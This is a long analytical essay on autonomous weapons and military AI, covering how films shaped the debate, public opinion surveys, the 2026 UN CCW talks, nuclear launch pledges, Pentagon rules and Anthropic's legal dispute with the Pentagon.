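The directive that followed *WarGames* dealt only with computer break-ins like the one in the film. The film also showed the dangers of replacing missile crews with a computer and of mistaking a simulation for an attack, but neither led to a comparable directive. Hacking may have received more attention because of its part in the plot, and because a president can order better computer security without questioning how the country would fight a nuclear war.

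The film also gave no guidance on who should fix the problem. NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of securing the nation's information systems, and civil libertarians in Congress objected that this would let the agency spy on Americans. According to BRG, the government all but abandoned the directive, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 limited the NSA's role to military computers.

### General Selva's "Terminator conundrum"

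In a January 2016 talk, Paul Selva, an Air Force general and then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, used *The Terminator* to ask for a public debate. According to the Brookings Institution's transcript, *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), Selva described a "terminator conundrum" that arises when a machine can kill and has an intelligence of its own. He asked how anyone would know with certainty what it was going to do.

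The moderator pointed out that a naval mine already explodes when it detects the right sound. Selva replied that engineers write the mine's code and test it until they know how it will behave, whereas a learning weapon would work out for itself what a target looks like. He would let a weapon learn a target's signature and identify the target, as long as a person decided whether to attack. The film title was therefore a label for a real technical problem, the unpredictability of learned behaviour. But his rule would also permit software that finds every target and leaves a person only to approve the list.

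Selva's use of the film changed over the next year or so. By August 2016, the conundrum included adversaries who would build such weapons whatever the law said. He wanted to examine treaties but expected that "there will be violators", according to Washington Examiner's *'Terminator conundrum'*. Still, Garamone (2017) reports his argument that agreed limits are needed as a baseline for judging whether a state is on its way to breaking them. This is a useful reply to people who dismiss arms control because some states will cheat.

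In April 2017 Selva used *Terminator 2* to reassure people. He said general AI was the T-1000, the film's shape-shifting assassin, and that the military wasn't interested in it. C4ISRNET's *AI that can kill military takes a pass* (2017) contrasts general AI with narrow AI. About three weeks later the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which grew into the system that American staff used to rank targets in Iran. Selva had been open about this kind of work, saying in 2016 that AI would mine data on an opponent to improve operational decisions. But people who thought the T-1000 was the danger had little reason to ask about Maven.

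### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

Before *Slaughterbots* was made, Russell, Tegmark and Walsh had warned in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* of cheap micro-robots that could anonymously kill thousands of people. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, turned this idea into the film. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, showed it in Geneva on 13 November 2017, at a side event during the CCW experts' first formal meeting. Cussins (2017) reports in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* that he appears at the end of the film to warn that the technology already exists.

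*Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), the campaigners' own account of the meeting, credits the film with a central part in two weeks of press coverage. There is much less evidence that it influenced governments. The number of states calling for a ban rose from 19 to 22 that week, but Brazil and Iraq announced their support on the day of the showing, and governments usually settle such positions in advance. The United States, Russia, Britain and Israel strongly opposed even discussing a political commitment. The states at the meeting agreed to ten more days of talks in 2018.

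The chairman, Amandeep Gill, answered complaints about the slow pace by saying that "the robots are not taking over the world" and that humans were still in charge, according to Next Nature (2017). His reply addressed the fear in *The Terminator* that machines will take over, but not the danger in *Slaughterbots*, which comes from the humans who control the weapons.

Scharre replied to the film itself. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he called it effective propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument. He accepted that the technology existed, but Mind Matters (2018) quotes four assumptions that he thought ranged from questionable to fanciful:

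- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Russell and his colleagues answered in an article excerpted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). They argued that if a weapon needs no individual supervision, a few people can launch it in almost unlimited numbers, so it can become a weapon of mass destruction. They also noted that Switchblade, a small anti-personnel drone, was already in mass production.

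The strongest point in their reply is about how many people an attack would need. By CSIS's count, each piloted drone takes three to six people, so an attack with 1,000 drones at once would need 3,000 to 6,000. Few terrorist groups could recruit and train that many without someone revealing the plan. If the drones choose their own targets, a handful of people might be enough.

The war in Ukraine has since made some of Scharre's objections look weaker. Both sides use small armed drones in huge numbers, and jamming, one of the main defences, works less well against autonomous drones. But both sides use these small drones against soldiers and vehicles, and no well-documented attack resembles the film's massacres of selected civilians.

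Whether a treaty would help depends mostly on where terrorists would get the drones. Scharre points out that they already have access to the technology. If they can build what they need from shop-bought parts, a ban on military production won't stop them. But a workshop might produce dozens of drones, while the film's attacks need thousands, which would probably have to come from a factory or a stolen stockpile. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, compares the proposed ban with the one on biological weapons. He credits that ban with creating such a powerful stigma that bioterror attacks are very rare, even though states have cheated. The comparison is only partly convincing, because biological weapons are also hard to make, and factories can lawfully make civilian drones that someone later converts. *Slaughterbots* therefore makes a better case for controlling the production and sale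 of anti-personnel swarms than for restricting how armies select targets in battle.

The film's name stayed in use after the dispute. Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, used it in 2020 when he called for a global ban, according to Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns Against 'Slaughterbots' and Urges Global Ban on Autonomous Weaponry*. The institute released a sequel before the CCW's 2021 talks, according to CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021).

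### How campaigners dealt with Hollywood

*Slaughterbots* was a change of approach for a movement that had tried to distance itself from science fiction. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, interviewed leading campaigners and observed key campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Carpenter had described much of the background in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

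Disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, six years after scientists began raising the alarm. Scientists had asked the groups for help several years before the launch, but the groups refused because they feared that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. By then journalists had long been illustrating stories about military robots with Terminators, so the campaigners adopted the phrase "killer robots" to get the comparison out of the way and move on to the law. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, but they spoke to governments about distinction, proportionality and meaningful human control.

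According to Carpenter, defenders of the weapons mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* on the floor of the CCW's May 2014 meeting to portray their opponents' case as hype, while no campaigner mentioned either film in arguments there. Nils Melzer, an invited expert, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

The 2016 study is about *constitutive* effects, meaning that stories help to form the terms in which people understand and discuss a problem. Interviews are better suited to showing this than to showing that a film made a government adopt a policy. Carpenter's evidence does show fairly clearly that the fear of sounding like science fiction delayed the campaign. This is the opposite of the critics' claim that science fiction created it.

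Much of this comes from the campaigners, who had good reason to play down Hollywood's influence and weren't entirely consistent about it. The study's bibliography includes two 2014 posts by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". In 2017 the campaign hosted the first showing of *Slaughterbots*. Sober legal language may have brought too little attention, though that is a guess.

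### Are the films a distraction?

The charge of "Hollywood paranoia" is that campaigners frighten the public with films because their real case is thin. Carpenter traces versions of it to technology writers at NBC News and Forbes, and to Arkin, who criticised the coalition for "pathos" and "hype". The charge doesn't answer the main arguments, because Sparrow's argument about responsibility and Heyns's about dignity don't depend on any film. Carpenter's surveys also give little support to the idea that *The Terminator* explains public opposition.

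Citing a film doesn't always avoid the argument, however. Scharre was entitled to pick apart the assumptions in *Slaughterbots* because it was campaign material. Melzer's slide was different, because nobody at the meeting was defending the plot of *Terminator 2*. Campaigners can't prevent such references by being careful because, as Carpenter observes in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, the media and independent bloggers supply most of the science fiction. The Wall Street Journal's headline on the 2014 meeting, for example, was "Judgment Day for Killer Robots".

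Some people who want more restriction worry that films make the danger look like malice in a distant future, which draws attention away from software that recommends targets today. The host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Robots Kill* podcast remarks that so many good films lead people to imagine machines turning against their creators. Her guest, Scharre, replies that the real change is in where the human is involved.

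The complaint fits the posters better than the films. In *Dr. Strangelove*, *WarGames* and *Slaughterbots*, no machine hates anyone. In the most frightening scene in *WarGames*, a general has a few minutes to decide whether the data on his screens are real, which is very close to the problem of decision support. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, also finds great variety in killer-robot fiction and asks why the uprising became the version that matters politically. She suspects that it expresses a worry people already have about autonomous killing. Another reason may be that a metal skeleton makes a better news photograph than a ranked list of coordinates.

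Programs that recommend targets would probably have received less attention even without the films. The groups behind the campaign came from humanitarian disarmament, which had won bans on objects such as landmines and blinding lasers. That tradition extends easily to a drone that picks its own victims, but not to a program whose output an officer approves. Nobody seems to have measured how much the films added to this neglect. Selva's T-1000 is only one example, but it shows how convenient the comparison can be for officials, since a defence ministry can truthfully promise that it isn't building Skynet while its staff rush through a list of recommended targets.

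## Public opinion and whether fiction changes it

Researchers have been asking people since 2013 what they think of autonomous weapons and what would change their minds. In most of these surveys, more people oppose the weapons than support them, but many would accept a weapon that made fewer mistakes than humans do. Films seem to explain little of the opposition, so an official who promises not to build Skynet may be addressing a fear the public doesn't have.

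### Carpenter's 2013 survey

In May 2013 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans two questions on behalf of Charli Carpenter. Respondents first read that people pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing weapons that could choose targets and fire without human involvement. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that 39% strongly opposed the trend towards using such weapons in war, 16% somewhat opposed it, 26% were in favour and 18% weren't sure. On the second question, 53% supported a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to take a life, 19% opposed it and 28% weren't sure.

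Critics had accused the campaign of scaring people with the phrase "killer robots", so Carpenter varied the wording. Half the respondents read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots", and the second question either named the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or described it in neutral terms. The wording made almost no difference to the answers. With about 500 people in each group, a gap of six points could be chance, so the survey rules out a large effect but not a small one. Both versions also described a machine that decides whom to shoot, which may have alarmed respondents whatever it was called.

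Carpenter reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) that active-duty troops were the group most opposed to these weapons. That finding may not hold up, because fewer than 1% of American adults are on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include only a handful.

Opposition to autonomous weapons extends beyond the United States. A December 2018 Ipsos poll across 26 countries, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found 61% opposed and 22% in favour, according to Human Rights Watch (2019).

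### Horowitz's experiment and the dispute over conscience

Campaigners cite such figures partly because of the Martens Clause, a passage in the law of armed conflict that applies the "dictates of public conscience" to cases that treaties don't cover. They argue that if most people find a weapon abhorrent, it may already be unlawful.

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firmly people opposed autonomous weapons. Among respondents who heard no arguments, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Support rose among those told that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Foreign competition seems to have a similar effect. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying that moral qualms "go away" once people hear that adversaries are already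 developing and deploying the technology. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports the same pattern in a Gallup poll, in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion shifted when the question supposed that another country was building them.

Horowitz concluded that it was too early to claim that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience. Carpenter disagreed, and the two debated this on a political science blog. She objected that he had given people military reasons to accept the weapons without mentioning likely harms, such as dead civilians. She argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, and that he had asked them to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer".

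Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He had told some respondents that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons, and had left out a version in which they were less effective because he expected it would only increase opposition. He also doubted that any question is neutral. Someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones for reasons unrelated to autonomy, and people often can't explain their moral attitudes in a survey. Most people know little about the subject, so politicians and campaigners will shape their views once it becomes prominent.

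Carpenter is right that an answer given after hearing one side's case reveals little about conscience, but a first reaction to something a person has never thought about isn't a very good guide either. Her question mentioned that several nations were developing the weapons, which may have reduced the opposition she measured. Horowitz's method seems better for predicting politics, because rivals are building such weapons and governments will keep saying so.

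A University of Maryland survey comes closer to measuring considered opinion. Respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against a ban, all reviewed by experts from both sides. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was down slightly from 81% in 2024, and Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) hardly differed. The result suggests that public opposition to these weapons persists after people hear a fair case for the other side, though respondents didn't have to give anything up to approve of a treaty. It is unclear whether any poll could settle the legal point, since lawyers interpret the Martens Clause in different ways.

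### Accuracy, blame and dignity

In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested whether the public cares most about mistakes, responsibility or dignity. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander has to attack a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose pilot chooses the target or a drone that uses a computer program to choose it. Respondents said which drone they preferred.

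The researchers divided respondents into five groups and gave each group different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. They report 7% for the first group and odds ratios comparing the groups. Together, these figures imply roughly the other percentages in the table.

| What respondents learned | Preferred the autonomous drone |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the risk | 7% |
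| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13% |
| Same risk, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | About the same |
| The piloted drone is modestly riskier | About 61% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | About 66% |

The jump from 13% to 61% is the main result. When the risks are equal, even a faint dislike of autonomy can decide the choice, so the 13% figure shows how widespread the dislike is but not how strong. For roughly half the respondents, a modest gain in accuracy outweighed that dislike. Yet about a third still chose the piloted drone when it was much more dangerous to civilians, and widening the gap in risk didn't significantly reduce their number. These people look like principled opponents, although some may not have believed the figures.

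People also assume that autonomous drones make more mistakes than piloted ones. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the story without any risk figures and guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the piloted one.

Promising that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In another survey, 57% of respondents thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone they preferred. Sparrow's argument may still be right, but it doesn't seem to shape public opinion.

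The evidence on dignity is weaker because Rosendorf and colleagues didn't vary dignity experimentally. In a follow-up survey a month later, 836 of the original respondents rated how far they agreed that, for example, only humans should be allowed to kill humans. Those who cared more about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many set the concern aside when the piloted drone was riskier. Most people don't seem to share Heyns's view that being killed by a machine is a special indignity. In the other survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, though 41% thought killing by a computer program was less ethical.

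In a 2020 Ipsos survey that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, however, 66% of opponents said the weapons would "cross a moral line", while 42% worried about technical malfunctions. People choosing reasons from a list can select several without ranking them, but participants in the drone experiment had to choose between accuracy and human control. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people would give up.

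A large limitation of the study is that respondents received the error rates as established fact from previous operations. In a real war, the figures would come from the armed force that wanted to use the weapon. Rosendorf and colleagues warn that limits on autonomous weapons may lose public support if the machines become more accurate. Support could also fall if governments merely claimed that the machines had become more accurate.

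### Opinion in 2026

Most surveys ask only about weapons that choose their own targets. In January 2026 Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, about a wider range of military uses. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, had respondents rate how appropriate each of these was on a seven-point scale:

- finding enemy supply routes in satellite images
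- recommending safe evacuation routes during combat
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying potential targets for future air strikes
- suggesting attack options during combat
- a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention

The last use had the least support in every country, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system, and support would probably have been lower for a drone that hunts people. Of the three lethal uses, identifying targets had the most support.

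The public is therefore least uneasy about the kind of lethal software whose harm is best documented. A government could expect less public pressure to restrict software that recommends targets than to ban killer robots. But the survey took place a month before the strike on the school at Minab, and the strike might have changed some answers.

People who thought AI good for society were much more likely to support its military uses, and hawkish people somewhat more likely. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy hardly predicted attitudes to the six uses taken together, though it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues were surprised that people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. They suggest that such people regard AI as powerful and don't want their country to fall behind. Another possibility is that some respondents choose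 high numbers on every scale, which would make almost any two answers rise together. That would also help explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive, which the researchers hadn't expected either.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was about mass domestic surveillance as well as weapons, gave American pollsters a concrete case. In *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research asked voters whether they sided with the company or with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. While the dispute was coming to a head, the think tank ITIF had commissioned a poll from the research company Morning Consult, and it published the results as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Morning Consult also ran a poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *Three Quarters of Americans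 Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) gives the sample and method.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITIF | 1,976 adults, 25 February | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons? | 53% yes; 29% say the military must have full access |
| ITIF | Same | Is penalising Anthropic justified? | 47% call it overreach; 29% call it necessary for national security |
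| ITIF | Same | What should happen with AI-controlled weapons? | 49% research but don't deploy; 21% deploy |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2,200 adults, 6–8 March | What should the government do if a company refuses to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons? | 41% negotiate limits; 12% require the uses; 16% ban the company from business; 31% not sure |
| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, 8–12 March | Anthropic or Hegseth? | Nearly half side with Anthropic |

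In both Morning Consult polls, about three in ten Americans took the government's side, counting those who would require the uses or ban the company. The war with Iran began between the two polls, but their questions differ too much to show whether the war changed public opinion.

Support for the company is harder to interpret. Both polls asked about surveillance and weapons in the same question, so someone who fears the government reading their messages but has no view on drones would count as a supporter of limits on both. Pollsters could easily fix this by asking half the sample about surveillance and the other half about weapons. The March question also had no option for the government to accept the refusal, so people who wanted that had to choose negotiation or "not sure".

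Many respondents may also have known little about how the military was using AI. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) describes a September 2026 poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, in which only 8% of Americans said they had heard "a lot" about AI's use in the Iran war. Opinions based on so little information could change quickly if another strike like the one at Minab made the news, or if officials credited AI with saving American lives.

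These polls are even less informative about public opinion on AI in nuclear decisions. None of the six uses in the nine-country survey involved nuclear weapons. In a July 2026 poll of 1,559 American citizens, YouGov (2026) found that 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did. People who distrust AI in this way would presumably not want a machine to order a nuclear launch, but they might not object to AI in early-warning systems, where a leader formally still makes the decision.

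### Whether films cause the opposition

Kevin Young and Carpenter examined fiction's influence in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of them about killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had just been thinking about the films, and the rest answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots".

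Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder made them even more opposed. This was true only of the most devoted viewers. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words.

The reminder is a different kind of evidence from the viewing habit because Young and Carpenter controlled who got it. They can say with some confidence that a brief mention of films doesn't turn most people against the weapons, but their experiment doesn't measure what the films have done over the decades. Nearly everyone in both halves would have known what a Terminator was before the survey. If people already picture one whenever they read about armed robots, mentioning the film adds nothing, even if the film shaped that picture.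 The written explanations can't rule this out, because people often don't know where a fear came from.

Viewing habits reflect years of exposure, but people choose what to watch, and the reasons for their choice may also affect their views on weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 people follow technology closely, and that 60% of them watch a lot of science fiction, compared with 20% of the other 800. Suppose also that 70% of the first group and 50% of the second oppose autonomous weapons, regardless of what they watch. Opposition would then be about 59% among heavy viewers and 52% among everyone else, even though no film had changed anyone's mind. People who already worry about intelligent machines may also seek out films about them.

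Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured, such as age and education. The finding about devoted fans also rests on a small part of the sample. If devoted fans were a tenth of it, the study would be comparing about 50 who got the reminder with about 50 who didn't, and a difference of nearly 20 points could be due to chance.

Even if films caused all the extra opposition among fans, they could explain only a little of the national figure. If what they had watched raised opposition by 20 points among a tenth of the public, overall opposition would be two points higher, which is far too little to account for the 55% in Carpenter's survey.

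People who watch more science fiction also tend to support many other technologies. Earlier surveys linked watching it to favourable views of AI, gene editing and therapeutic cloning. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist, uploading a human mind to a computer and making other planets habitable. Those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, politics and overall viewing. On a five-point scale, support for mind uploading was about 0.9 points higher among people who watched nearly every day than among those who seldom did. Following science and technology news predicted support more strongly than watching science fiction did.

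These results are correlations too, and the researchers accept that support for the technology might lead people to the films. But the results make it hard to believe that science fiction simply teaches people to fear machines. Frightening stories may even create enthusiasm, as the 1992 horror film *The Lawnmower Man* did for virtual reality. Fans may have thought more about new technology and hold stronger opinions about it, favourable for a habitable Mars and hostile for a robot that kills, which would explain both sets of findings. Alternatively, killer-robot films may have their own influence, which a question about science fiction in general would not reveal.

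An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator*, *WarGames* or a film without machines, then ask them about weapons several weeks later, when the immediate fright had worn off. They should ask about both robots and software that recommends targets, since a film might alarm people about one but not the other. The experiment would still not measure the effect of 40 years of such films on a whole society, because there is no comparable society that never saw them.

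## Rules set by governments and limits set by AI companies

Most people in these surveys want limits on autonomous weapons, and so do most governments that have taken a position at the UN. In practice, the effect of any limits depends on whether the armed forces that own such weapons will accept them, and whether anyone could detect violations. Governments and companies have tried several kinds of restriction, with very different results.

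### The UN talks

The CCW's experts agreed in September 2026 on elements of an instrument, but dropped some of its content to reach consensus. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. That requirement would have applied to systems that recommend targets.

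On 29 October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained and five voted against. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The vote probably overstates support for a treaty, because "an instrument" can also mean voluntary guidelines. At the CCW's review conference three weeks later, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted only 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Part of the gap may be because only 128 states belong to the CCW.

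Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the end. Early on Saturday 21 November, the members settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have two years to do this and may also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding text was still open, while the ICRC regretted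 a missed opportunity.

The change of wording matters, but probably less than campaigners suggest. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled the purpose of the talks, which delegates can now spend two years arguing about. But the CCW would still have needed consensus to adopt the protocol, so Russia could have blocked it in 2028 instead. The CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war.

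The objectors gave different reasons. The United States and Russia have long preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Some delegations argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) think the leading developers just want to avoid restrictions. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reports that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

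The argument that existing law is enough is partly right, because the law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. But it doesn't specify how much an officer must know about a target, or how long the officer must have to examine it, before approving an attack that software has recommended. A new rule could set those requirements. A rule that only repeats the need for "human judgment" would add very little, so the argument is stronger against the diluted text than against what campaigners asked for.

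Russia and the United States were also less isolated than the October vote suggests. Antena 3, relaying The Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also says that European and NATO states, along with Ukraine, China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were willing to support one. The two lists overlap, so some of these governments may prefer guidelines but be willing to accept a treaty. China's willingness also depends on how it defines the weapons. In 2018 it proposed a definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons that covered only those that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, and hardly any army would want such a weapon.

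States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says governments can agree a treaty in 15 months. Such a treaty could bind its members, discourage their companies from making banned weapons, and make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere. It would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel. It also wouldn't reassure governments that argue from competition, since they are worried about rivals who wouldn't sign.

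A treaty that includes the main military powers therefore looks unlikely before 2028, but one without them is feasible. Such a treaty could help keep anti-personnel drones off the open market, because many of the countries that might make or buy them would be members. It would do much less to prevent a flash war between great powers.

### Promises about nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the area of military AI where rival governments have come closest to agreement. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain, France and China, have said in some form that humans will decide on the use of these weapons. In a 2022 joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. At a meeting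 in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The 2022 promise also covers *informing* the decision, so it arguably requires a person to help judge whether an early warning of incoming missiles is real. The 2024 statement covers only the decision itself. A president who launched after one minute, based on an alarm that only software had assessed, would have complied with it. This gap is serious because false alarms are one of the most likely causes of an accidental nuclear war.

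Automatic retaliation might also fit the promises if a government read them loosely. If the American "dead hand" launched a response that the president had chosen in advance, the government could claim that a human had made the decision, even though the president had made it months earlier about a hypothetical attack. A better promise would require a person to decide whether to retaliate once the warning arrives, and to have the authority to refuse.

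The promises also don't restrict advice. They would allow a frontier model to draft every option a president sees, recommend one and estimate the enemy's reaction.

These pledges require governments to give up very little, which is probably why they made them. No leader obviously wants to hand the decision to a machine, and a state with missile submarines at sea doesn't need to. The pledges are therefore weak evidence that the same governments would give up something they wanted. They still have some value, because a government that later wanted an automatic system would have to break its promise or explain it away, and officials who opposed the system could point to the promise.

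The most useful next step might be for states to make a narrower promise, that no assessment of an attack will reach a leader unless two kinds of sensor support it and staff have checked both. Most of the officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 had this kind of help from other sensors and staff. The promise would be harder to make than the present ones, because a government that expects only six minutes of warning might feel it had no time for the check. Outsiders couldn't easily confirm that a state was keeping the promise, but a state has its own reasons to avoid launching by mistake.

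### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. Besides a review by senior officials, it requires tests showing that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request an operator's input. Operators must be trained and have controls that clearly show what the weapon is doing.

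Some of these rules address failures seen in past accidents. For example, better displays and training might have prevented the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

But these are instructions that a department has given itself. A defence secretary can rewrite them, so they depend on leaders who want to keep them. They also largely do not cover software that only recommends targets. The directive still has some force, because a programme manager who ignores it risks losing a programme.

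American policy is moving towards faster use of military AI, as the targeting principles of April 2026 suggest. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered an updated directive, and the Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command could improve safety by collecting expertise now scattered across the services, but it could also lobby to field its own weapons, as new military organisations often do.

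Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions and describes a gap caused by disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. How that disagreement is resolved will determine what the directive covers, including whether it applies to agents that run only on a server. The directive's wording also matters to at least one AI company, OpenAI, whose contract refers to it.

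### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of the dispute from a court petition. In that account, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under terms written for government, then insisted in September 2025 that it be allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

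The company made the second exclusion because it considered AI not yet reliable enough. Unlike Heyns's argument from dignity, this objection would no longer apply if the models became good enough. The company objected to surveillance on principle.

The Pentagon replied mainly that the department, "not a private company", must determine what its AI tools can safely do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The democratic argument for this view is that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but can't remove a company's board. The usual answer is that a company that declines to sell for some purpose isn't commanding anyone, and the government can still buy elsewhere.

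On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March, Hegseth designated it a *supply chain risk*, a label normally used for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work.

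Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage it, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court in Washington, three judges |
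| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the designation | 8 April: refuses to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: strikes it down | 25 September: upholds it, 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Lin held that a company that openly enforces a contract's terms in good faith isn't an adversary committing sabotage. She also found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic, violating the company's right to free speech. The government's behaviour since March has given her findings some support. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that officials were defending the designation in court while working out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, against cyber threats. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has called Mythos a separate national security matter.

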